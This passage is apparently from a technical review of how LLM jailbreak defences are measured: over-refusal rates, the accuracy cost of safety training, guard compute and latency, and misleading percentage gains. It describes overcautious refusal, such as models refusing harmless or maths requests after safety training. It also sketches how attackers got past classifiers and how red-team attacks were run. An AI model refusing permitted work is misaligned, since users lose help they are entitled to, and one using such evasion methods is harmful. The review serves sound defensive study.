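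Searching for refusal phrases was also less reliable here than in *OR-Bench*. Over all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's pool, including harmful ones, the search gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5, compared with 20.9% and 11.5% from two language-model judges. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 tended to refuse in conversational language that the search missed.

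### Boundary sets and real traffic

Almost every request in a boundary set is borderline, but only some real traffic is. If a share b of harmless traffic is borderline, then

$$\text{over-refusal on traffic} = b \times \text{rate on borderline requests} + (1-b) \times \text{rate on ordinary requests}.$$

In an invented example, defence P refuses 20% of borderline requests and no ordinary ones, while defence Q refuses 5% of borderline requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones.

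| Harmless traffic | Over-refusal, P | Over-refusal, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% borderline (a general chatbot) | 0.20% | 0.55% |
| 30% borderline (a toxicology service) | 6.0% | 1.9% |

P looks four times as bad as Q on a boundary set, but on the general chatbot it refuses fewer than half as many harmless requests as Q. The toxicology service would do better with Q. Neither a boundary set nor a sample of general traffic alone would be enough for both operators.

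Sharma and colleagues measured how often Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers blocked several kinds of traffic. The 0.38-point rise in refusals on real traffic was measured at thresholds that allowed a rise of up to five points on OR-Bench. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public chat dataset, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers made more errors on harder questions, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By the identity above, the GPQA error rate would remove about a quarter of a model's chemistry score on that benchmark even if the model still knew the chemistry.

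When a defence is tested on real traffic, some of the requests are harmful, so a refusal isn't necessarily a mistake. Somebody has to read a sample of the refused requests to estimate how many were harmless.

### USEBench and its combined score

Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can’t Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, built a benchmark called USEBench to measure all of this alongside safety. It has three parts:

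- **U-Bench** tests usefulness with 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.
- **S-Bench** tests safety by applying six attacks to 520 harmful requests.
- **E-Bench** tests over-refusal with 500 requests that merely sound harmful, half labelled harmless and half controversial.

The tests covered seven models (Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Mistral) with seven defences. The defences were a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that look like gibberish; SmoothLLM; three prompt changes (self-reminder, PAT and ICD); and two training methods (SafeUnlearn and CST).

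The self-reminder, an instruction to put safety first, lowered no model's accuracy by more than two points, but it raised Llama 3's refusals on E-Bench from 19% to 76%. Testing only on exam questions would have missed nearly all of this harm. PAT, which adds computer-optimised safety text, lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 65% to 46% and raised its refusals on E-Bench from 8% to 39%.

Llama 2 lost the most accuracy, falling from 31% to 2% with PAT and to 3% with ICD, a prompt that includes an example of refusing a harmful request. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must mostly have refused or answered in the wrong format. When Mai and colleagues read Llama 2's responses to E-Bench under ICD, they found it refusing the harmful example in the ICD prompt instead of the user's request. If this also happened on U-Bench, changing the example might restore much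 of the lost accuracy without retraining.

Formatting can also produce an apparent gain. One Mistral model's score rose from 18% to 50% after SafeUnlearn, a method meant to remove harmful knowledge. Mai and colleagues found that the model had become better at answering in the requested format, not more knowledgeable.

Responses that apologise and then answer count as failures on both safety and over-refusal. S-Bench counts them as successful attacks because the attacker gets the content, and E-Bench counts them as refusals because they are annoying to read. Both choices are reasonable, but a defence that makes a model apologise more without changing what it answers would do worse on E-Bench and no better on S-Bench.

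The three results combine into one score, USEIndex, through a geometric mean:

$$\text{USEIndex} = \sqrt[3]{\text{accuracy} \times (1-\text{ASR}) \times (1-\text{over-refusal rate})}.$$

Because the formula multiplies, one very bad result pulls down the whole score. CST cost Llama 3 only four points of accuracy, but the model then refused 95% of E-Bench, and its index was 0.31. (Giving the three measures equal weight is itself a choice.)

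The published index was 0.63 with no defence, 0.65 for SafeUnlearn and between 0.59 and 0.64 for the other defences except CST, which suggests that SafeUnlearn helps only slightly. However, the undefended figure averages all seven models, while SafeUnlearn's covers two and CST's covers one. Recalculating the undefended index on matching models gives a different picture:

| Defence | Models | Index, undefended | Index, defended |
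|---|---|---|---|
| SafeUnlearn | Mistral v0.2, Vicuna | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CST | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

SafeUnlearn's improvement and CST's harm are both much larger than they first appeared. But about half of SafeUnlearn's 0.16-point gain on the index comes from Mistral's better formatting. If Mistral's accuracy had stayed at 18%, the index would have risen only to 0.57. Better formatting would be of little use to an operator whose software can already read Mistral's untidy answers, so the index overstates SafeUnlearn's benefit in that case.

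### The accuracy cost of safety training

Researchers call the performance a model loses through safety training the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as inevitable and cites earlier work that found it in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. If J is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks,

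$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\ J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}}\big).$$

This definition doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, so refusing a mathematics problem adds as much to the tax as answering it incorrectly.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. With DirectRefusal, a data set of short, fixed thoughts followed by refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three benchmarks almost halved. SafeChain, a data set with longer reasoning, lowered accuracy by seven points and left harmful answers at 30.8%. Another model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training without becoming safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

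In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training lowered accuracy because other models or people had written the training text in a style unfamiliar to the model. They had s1.1-7B rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With DirectRefusal, this raised average accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they also used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

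The table gives average accuracy before and after safety training. The studies used different benchmarks, so the averages are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4% → 32.5% |
| | | SafeChain | 63.4% → 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8% → 18.5% |
| | | R1-ACT | 57.8% → 21.1% |
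| | | STAR-1 | 57.8% → 40.7% |
| | | DirectRefusal, rephrased, with QLoRA | 57.8% → 59.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5% → 64.8% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4% → 73.8% |

The loss therefore depends heavily on the data and the training method, and it isn't inevitable. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that training a small set of added weights made models about as safe as full training did, while keeping their reasoning close to its original level on four benchmarks. The preference training that Guan and colleagues tested on ordinary chat models also lowered MMLU scores by less than one point on average.

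Some of the largest apparent losses of capability may be over-refusal. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2%, and the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 100% to 49.8%. Xie and colleagues found that the model repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question" on XSTest. They say these phrases also explain why its answers to the mathematics problems were so unlike the original model's. If the model was refusing mathematics problems too, some of the lost accuracy reflects unwillingness to answer, but nobody can calculate how much without the share of problems it answered.

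Harmless training examples seem to reduce over-refusal. The model trained on R1-ACT's full set of 959 examples, which includes harmless requests, answered 81.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. When trained on only ten of the examples, all harmful, it answered 43.8%. Training on the full set still lowered the model's average on the reasoning benchmarks by 37 points, so a model can keep answering most borderline requests while doing much worse at reasoning.

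SAVeR² tries to prevent the loss during training. At each step it calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r .$$

When the two changes agree, the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive and the safety change stays the same. The protection is approximate because it relies on each step being small. Without this protection, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%.

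Sun and colleagues report that their method eliminates the safety tax, but the 7B model's 64.8% average does not reflect its substantial over-refusal. That average appears to come from the version trained without extra harmless examples, since the safety scores are identical. This version refused 47.7% of harmless prompts across three boundary sets, compared with 4.7% for the base model. Adding harmless examples reduced refusals to 22.3%, still almost five times the base model's rate.

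### Testing the tasks the system will serve

The 7B model's average benchmark score fell by only 0.7 points, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Small gains on three other benchmarks kept the average nearly level. Five rival safety methods also lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score, by between 4 and 10 points, so the drop is probably not chance. For an operator running a coding assistant, the LiveCodeBench drop matters more than the change in the average.

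On the 14B model, the average score rose by half a point even though the MMLU score fell by three points. The model solved one more problem on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. AIME has the same weight in the average as the much larger MMLU, and without that one problem the average would have fallen slightly.

An average score can hide a total loss of capability in one subject. If a guard blocked all ten virology questions in U-Bench, the overall score would fall by at most 10/570, or 1.8 percentage points. That drop might be acceptable for a general chatbot, but the blocking would make the model useless to a virology laboratory.

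An operator can find such losses with a few hundred harmless requests like those the system will receive, including enough from each important subject to score it separately. The base model and the defended system should answer them under the same instructions and length limit. For each subject, the operator can then record the share of requests that the guard blocked, the share that the model refused, the share answered in an unusable format, and the accuracy of the remaining answers. Where both systems answered correctly, people who don't know which system wrote which answer can compare the answers for quality.

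## How is runtime cost measured when defences pay at different times?

Retraining a model as a defence takes extra computation mostly before launch, while adding a guard takes a little more on every request. A model that reasons about safety before answering uses more computation and makes users wait. No single unit covers all these demands, and a defence that looks efficient in one unit can look inefficient in another.

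### Units of cost

A language model first reads the whole prompt, processing the tokens in parallel, and then writes the answer one token at a time. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) explains that reading is limited by the GPU's arithmetic speed and writing by its memory speed. A guard that reads a prompt and gives a one-word verdict is therefore much faster than one of the same size that writes out its reasoning.

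| Unit | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | Calculations per token or request | Time spent fetching data or waiting in a queue |
| Tokens | Text that all the models read and write | The size of each model, and the slower pace of writing |
| Time to first token | Wait before the model starts writing | Later pauses, and reasoning that the user can't see |
| Total latency | Wait until the last token | Work that runs in parallel |
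| Throughput | Requests that a machine completes per second | How long each user waits |
| Memory | GPU space for extra models and data | How long each request occupies the GPU |
| Energy | Electricity per request | The purchase of hardware, and delays |
| Price | What the operator pays a provider | The provider's discounts and margins |

A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 377,000 operations per token, because the main model has already computed the activations. The probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations than the guard.

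Defences can rank in opposite orders on time and memory. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that, in tests on Llama-3-8B, a perplexity filter took 0.20 seconds but used 21 GB of GPU memory, because it has to load a language model to score the text. GradientCuff, which queries the protected model repeatedly, took about 40 seconds but used only 1.8 GB. The filter may not fit on a GPU that is nearly full, and few people would wait 40 seconds for a chatbot to reply.

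Latency can also miss computation that runs in parallel. The SelfDefend guard runs a second model alongside the main one. Wang and colleagues found that this added almost no delay, but the operator still pays for the second model's computation.

Token counts are a better guide to runtime cost when the model stays the same. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that latency and energy rose with the number of output tokens, and that SmoothLLM raised both by more than 400% on one model. But if some of those tokens are hidden reasoning, the time to the first token is a poor measure of the user's wait. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore adds a separate measure, the time to the first visible token.

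### Conditions for a fair timing

Every defence has to be timed on the same hardware and software. *DoubtProbe* ran most of its defences on one server, handling one request at a time after a warm-up prompt. It alternated between defences so that a busy spell on the server wouldn't slow only one of them, and it timed harmless and harmful prompts separately. But it reached the Llama Guard versions through an outside provider, so their times also depend on the network and the provider's hardware.

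Testing one request at a time measures the delay a defence adds on an idle server. Real servers process requests in batches, which raises throughput but can make individual users wait. A guard that shares a GPU with the main model might add little delay when traffic is light and a lot when it is heavy. Agrawal and colleagues define a system's capacity as the most requests per second it can sustain within a stated latency limit. Measuring capacity with and without the defence would show how many more GPUs an operator needs to serve the same traffic.

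Answer length matters because writing takes most of the time in many conversations. Xu and colleagues measured these overheads:

| Defence | What it does | Added latency |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model | 0.21 s |
| Llama Guard | Runs a separate guard | 0.82 s |
| Self-reminder | Adds fewer than 50 tokens to the prompt | 1.36 s |
| Hidden State Guard | Checks the model's activations | 3.23 s |
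| Aligner | Rewrites the response | 29.68 s |

A short reminder added more time than an extra model, which is odd because reading fifty more tokens takes a small fraction of a second. The reminder may have led the model to write longer answers. Researchers can check this by timing every defence at one fixed answer length, then separately reporting how much each defence changes the natural length.

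Prompt lengths should also match those in the operator's traffic. In public records of Microsoft Azure traffic that Agrawal and colleagues analysed, the median coding request had 1,928 prompt tokens and 8 output tokens, while the median conversation had 928 and 41. A guard that reads only prompts would add proportionally more to the coding service's runtime than to the conversation service's.

Averages can hide long waits. Suppose one guard adds 0.4 seconds to every request, while another adds 0.1 seconds to 95% of requests and 6 seconds to the other 5%. Their average delays are almost the same, 0.4 and 0.395 seconds, but the second guard makes one request in twenty very slow. Agrawal and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution, or at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. In this example the 90th percentile is still 0.1 seconds, and only the 99th shows the 6-second delay.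 *DoubtProbe* timed five prompts of each kind, three times each, which is too few to estimate a 99th percentile.

Dividing latency by the number of tokens can also hide a delay. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two requests that each wait 10 seconds in a queue and then produce a token every 20 milliseconds. The request with 10 output tokens averages 1.02 seconds per token and the one with 1,000 averages 0.03, though both users waited equally long for the answer to start.

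### Training once or paying on every request

If a training defence takes T GPU-hours in advance and nothing afterwards, and a guard takes g GPU-hours per request, the two use equal computation after

$$n = \frac{T}{g}$$

requests. With invented figures of 10,000 GPU-hours for training and 0.00001 GPU-hours (0.036 seconds) per request for the guard,

$$n = \frac{10{,}000}{0.00001} = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000.$$

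A service with 100 million requests a day would reach a billion in ten days, after which training would use less computation. A service with one million a day would need almost three years. Each new base model needs its own training, so the smaller service may never reach a billion requests on one model. If the developer replaces the model every six months, training uses less computation only above about 5.5 million requests a day.

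The guard needs training too, and the retrained model may write longer answers than before. If the two defences take T₁ and T₂ GPU-hours to train and add g₁ and g₂ GPU-hours to each request, the break-even point is

$$n = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{g_2 - g_1}.$$

An operator who uses one guard for several models can divide its training among them, which moves the break-even point further away. The GPU-hours must also refer to the same kind of GPU, or the operator should convert them to money first. (None of this says which defence stops more attacks.)

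### Checking suspicious requests twice

A guard can use less computation by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only where the first finds something suspicious. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share q of requests reaches the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2 .$$

Suppose the first check adds 0.5% to the computation for every request, and the second adds 20% for the 5% of requests that reach it. The average increase is 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.5%, compared with 20% if the second check ran on every request. The requests that reach the second check still take 20.5% more computation. On a chemistry service where the first check flagged half the requests, the average increase would be 10.5%.

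The first check has to tolerate false alarms, because the second check never receives an attack that the first one misses. It also has to use very little compute. In Anthropic's first two-stage version, the light check used about a third as much compute as the heavy one, which ran on roughly 10% of traffic. By the formula, the light check accounts for 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.1), or 77%, of the total compute, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. In the next version, they used a probe as the first check and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

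Other companies use similar methods. Google has added probes to Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small classifiers that pick out content about biology or self-harm for a slower reasoning model to review, and says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some launches. Because that 16% is a share of the total, it equals 16 units of safety work for every 84 units of other work, an overhead of 19%. Comparing the 16% directly with another company's overhead would understate the compute used by OpenAI's safeguards.

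### What Anthropic's 40-fold saving refers to

The 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers is an estimate based on prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges with Claude, which averaged about 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, and calculated what the model and its two classifiers would cost at Anthropic's own prices per token. The figure therefore depends on the traffic. For example, using invented prices, if the main model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, and each token the classifiers read costs a quarter of the main model's input price, the overhead would be 22% on Anthropic's traffic but 8% with prompts and answers of 600 tokens each.

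In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The first was a version of the 2025 system, with separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. The second used a single "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the prompt, because attackers had found ways to disguise a response so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The third split the work into two stages, and the fourth used a probe for the first stage.

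| Design | Compute for the defence (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The abstract by Cunningham and colleagues reports a 40-fold saving "compared to our baseline exchange classifier", which is consistent with 150 / 3.5, or about 43. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving is 100 / 3.5, or about 29-fold. The larger figure is partly due to the exchange classifier using 50% more computation than the system it replaced. *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’*, a later summary from the United Nations University, lists the 40-fold saving under a comparison with "previous Constitutional Classifiers", which most readers would take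 to mean the 2025 system.

Only part of the saving comes from checking in stages. The first two-stage version used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but updating the heavy classifier alone gave a threefold saving. Agrawal and colleagues warn more generally that better engineering can make a new method look more efficient than it is.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 23.7% figure was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes less compute to run, so the same guard would add a larger percentage to it. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change of model. Even if both figures applied to the same model, the total computation for model and guard would fall by only 18%, from 123.7 units to 101.

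Anthropic also compares the 0.38% refusal figure from 2025 with the new 0.05% and calls the change an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things:

| | 2025 figure, 0.38% | 2026 figure, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Rise in refusals over the unguarded model | All queries that the classifiers flagged |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | One month of traffic |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
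| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The difference in what they count makes the new system's improvement look smaller, since some flagged queries are ones the model would have refused anyway, but the changes in model, traffic and training could exaggerate it. The 0.38% also amounts to only 19 conversations. The first and last rows of the earlier table are a closer comparison, and refusals fall by about a third between them, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The last step, adding the probe, raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. These refusal rates aren't strictly over-refusal rates, because real traffic includes some harmful requests.

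Human testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. At the previous version's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust. There is much stronger evidence that the probe reduced the compute needed to run the system.

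### Spending more reasoning on each request

An operator can let a reasoning model reason for longer before it answers, which may help it detect an attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the attack success rate (ASR) fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions.

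Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how long the models reasoned. But when the attacker could read the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust, perhaps because a longer chain of thought has more places for harmful content to appear. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, since some attacks extract it and others exploit models that use tools while they reason.

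The benefit also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust, and proposes that the benefit grows as attacks more closely resemble the model's training data. If so, longer reasoning would complement safety training but would be a poor substitute for it. Turning reasoning on even made one model, Pangu-Embedded-7B, less safe.

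Extra computation can improve robustness, but applying it to every request adds a lot of overhead. Adding 500 tokens of hidden reasoning to a 500-token answer doubles the output. At 50 tokens a second, it also delays the first visible word by ten seconds, for harmless users as well as attackers. A fair test would compare this with a guard that uses the same amount of extra computation. If the operator already uses long reasoning because it improves the answers, any robustness gained from it adds no overhead, and only reasoning beyond that level should count towards the defence's runtime cost.

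A guard can also reason, with the same drawback. OpenAI's *Technical report* on gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reasons about a written policy, warns that running it can take a lot of time and computation. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this guard, so the extra computation for reasoning isn't always worthwhile.

### When refusals make a system look faster

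An input guard that blocks a request saves the time the main model would have spent answering it. If the guard takes g seconds, an answer takes T seconds and the guard blocks a share b of requests, the average change in latency is

$$\Delta = g - bT .$$

A guard that takes 0.2 seconds and blocks 3% of requests, each of which would have taken 10 seconds to answer, saves an average of 0.3 seconds per request. The average time therefore falls by 0.1 seconds, even though everyone who gets an answer waits 0.2 seconds longer. Luo and Han measured a change of −0.02 seconds for one pair of input guards on ordinary requests.

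A guard can legitimately save time by blocking harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that several input guards added no noticeable delay under attack or even shortened the response time, while the same guard model took longer when it checked the response, because it had to wait for the model to finish. On harmless requests, however, any time saved comes from over-refusal. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of traffic, and a guard that refused that much before the main model started would have nearly halved that model's work.

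This could affect the advice operators get. Zhang and colleagues recommend a perplexity filter as a default for busy general-purpose assistants, partly because it adds little computation. They measured computation with three models on the Open Assistant data set, where those models fully refused about 43% of safe requests with the filter and 2% or fewer without it. If the blocked requests never reached the main model, some of the filter's apparent efficiency came from leaving requests unanswered.

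Timing whole attacks creates a different problem, because most tests stop once an attack succeeds. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) points out that this can make a weak defence look fast, and therefore times only the attacks that each defence stops. This avoids favouring defences that fail early, but each defence is then timed on a different set of prompts, all of them harmful. To find out how long ordinary users will wait, researchers should time the harmless requests that every defended system answered, and report separately how many requests each system blocked.

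## What does a single percentage gain hide?

A defence that lowers the ASR from 10% to 5% has cut it by five percentage points, or by half. Both statements are correct, and a paper could print either "5%" or "50%" as its headline gain. There are at least three other correct ways to describe the same result:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 10% − 5% | 5 points | Out of 100 attacks, how many fewer succeed? |
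| Relative reduction | 5 / 10 | 50% | By what share does the number of successful attacks fall? |
| Relative rise in attacks resisted | 5 / 90 | 5.6% | By what share does the number of failed attacks grow? |
| Odds ratio | (5/95) / (10/90) | 0.47 | By what factor do the odds of success change? |
| Expected attempts | 20 / 10 | Twice as many | How much longer must an attacker keep trying, on average? |

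If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5%, an operator who expects 1,000 attacks a month needs the absolute reduction, which predicts 50 fewer harmful answers. The expected number of attempts matters more to someone who wants to make attackers give up. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 10 attempts at 10% and 20 at 5%. The cost per success in *TRACE* also doubles if each goal gets one attempt.

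The odds are successes divided by failures. Statisticians like the odds ratio partly because counting failures instead of successes just inverts it. But it is the hardest of these measures to understand, according to the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and researchers often misread it as a ratio of rates. The mistake matters little when few attacks succeed. When the ASR falls from 80% to 40%, however, the odds ratio is 0.17, and a reader who makes this mistake would think the defence had cut successful attacks by 83% instead of 50%.

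### The starting value and the number of attempts

A relative reduction gives no information about how many attacks succeeded to begin with. All three defences below could claim a 50% reduction.

| ASR | Absolute reduction | Fewer successes in 1,000 attacks | Relative rise in attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 40% | 40 points | 400 | 200% |
| 10% → 5% | 5 points | 50 | 5.6% |
| 2% → 1% | 1 point | 10 | 1.0% |

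The gain also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a defence lowers the chance of success from 2% to 1% per attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 87% to 63%. The relative reduction shrinks from 50% to 27%, while the absolute reduction grows from 1 percentage point to 23. A 50% reduction measured with one attempt per goal therefore doesn't show that a defence would halve the successes of a persistent attacker. The defence in this example would still double the average number of attempts needed for a success, from 50 to 100.

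### Averages and zeros

Defence papers usually test several attacks and report an average. Suppose one attack's success rate falls from 80% to 40% and another's from 2% to 0%, with 100 goals each. The relative reductions are 50% and 100%, which average to 75%, but total successes fall from 82 to 40, a reduction of 51%. The 75% average gives the weak attack's two successes as much weight as the strong attack's 80. Pooling the counts before dividing avoids this. If an operator's attackers will all pick the stronger attack, the relevant result is its fall from 80% to 40%, not either average.

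A relative reduction is undefined if the undefended model stops every attack, because the calculation divides by zero. If the undefended model's attack success rate is nearly zero, the outcome on one goal can decide the result. A fall from one successful attack in 100 to none is a "100% reduction", but the same defence might let one attack through on the next run.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. When they combine ratios from several trials, they normally leave out any trial in which nobody in either group had the side effect, because it can't show which treatment is riskier. If only one group had no cases, most software adds half a case to each count. Cochrane notes that this usually biases the estimate towards no difference. An absolute reduction can always be calculated, but tests in which no attack succeeds add zeros to the average, which makes the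 defences look more alike.

### SecurityLingua's "4 times better"

*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence developed at Microsoft. A small model picks out the words in a prompt that seem to express what the user really wants, and the defence adds them to the main model's system prompt. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 1%, "4 times better than the next best defense method". The next best was Erase-and-check, which has a model check many variants of each prompt.

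The averages cover twelve tests, with four attacks on each of three models (Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The goals came from JailbreakBench, which has 100. If every test used all 100, each test's percentage is also a count, and multiplying an average by 12 gives the total out of 1,200. The last two columns show GPT-4's results on four sets of ordinary exam questions.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Average ASR | Extra tokens | Extra time | Accuracy | Refusals |
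|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 35.0% | – | – | 69.7% | – |
| SmoothLLM | 88 | 7.3% | 4,260 | 2.0 s | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 52 | 4.3% | About 9,000 | 4.2 s | 69.3% | 3.8% |
| SecurityLingua | 16 | 1.3% | 32 | 0.025 s | 72.0% | 0% |

The "4 times" matches the rounded averages, 4% and 1%, which differ by three percentage points. The counts of successful attacks, 52 and 16, give a ratio of 3.25. One attack, a random search over prompts, accounts for 30 of the 36 successes that separate the two defences, and 20 of those 30 were on Llama 2. Against the PAIR attack on GPT-4, Erase-and-check allowed one successful attack and SecurityLingua allowed two.

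In four of the twelve tests, no attack succeeded with either defence or with none, so those tests can't distinguish the two defences. Leaving them out raises the average attack success rates to 2.0% for SecurityLingua and 6.5% for Erase-and-check. The difference grows from 3 points to 4.5, but the ratio stays at 3.25.

Those four tests give a rough idea of the noise. Li and colleagues trained a jailbreak classifier for comparison, and in three of the tests the ASR with this classifier was between 2% and 4%. The classifier can only block requests, so it can't have made the models more willing to answer. The rise in ASR probably comes from randomness in the responses or from the judge's mistakes. A difference of a few points in a single test is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

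SecurityLingua's advantage in token use and speed is much larger than its advantage in robustness. It adds 32 tokens per request, while Erase-and-check adds about 9,000. The times in the table are for checks run one after another. Batching cuts Erase-and-check's delay to 0.88 seconds, which is still 35 times SecurityLingua's. The refusal figures come only from exam questions, so they don't show how often SecurityLingua would lead GPT-4 to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

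### Other headline gains

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence, ProAct, reduces attack success rates "by up to 94%". When the main model refuses a request, ProAct replaces the refusal with a fake answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful. Many attack programs revise a prompt until their own judge reports a success, so a convincing fake makes them stop early.

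The 94% is a fall in percentage points, from 94% to 0%, in the best of 96 tests. As a relative reduction it would be 100%. The averages over the 16 tests on each model are less dramatic:

| Base model | Average ASR | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% → 25.2% | 60.8 points | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.1% → 30.4% | 53.7 points | 64% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.1% → 17.4% | 53.6 points | 75% |
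| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% → 3.4% | 52.0 points | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.3% → 17.4% | 25.9 points | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% → 7.7% | 11.3 points | 60% |

ProAct looks most effective on Qwen2.5-7B by absolute reduction and on GPT-OSS-20B by relative reduction. The relative figures come from pooled results. For Llama-3-8B, averaging the relative reductions of the separate tests would give 77% instead of 60%, excluding two tests that started at zero. Six of the remaining 14 tests show a 100% reduction, but five of them started at 4% or lower.

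The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about whether a defence is worth adding to another one. Zhao, Peng and colleagues tested ProAct on GPT-4.1-mini with and without an output filter. Against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, ProAct lowered the average ASR from 91.3% to 29.8% without the filter and from 15.0% to 0.8% with it. The reduction was larger in percentage points without the filter (61.5 against about 14), but larger in relative terms with it (95% against 67%). For an operator who already runs the filter, the relevant change is the fall from 15.0% to 0.8%.

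ProAct didn't change scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, for the two models tested. But IFEval is unlikely to detect one obvious drawback, which is that if the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, ProAct would give the user a fake answer instead of a refusal. The robustness figures may also be inflated, because GPT-4.1-mini served both as the attackers' judge and as the model behind the defence. A different judge, or a person who tried to use the fake answer, might recognise it as fake.

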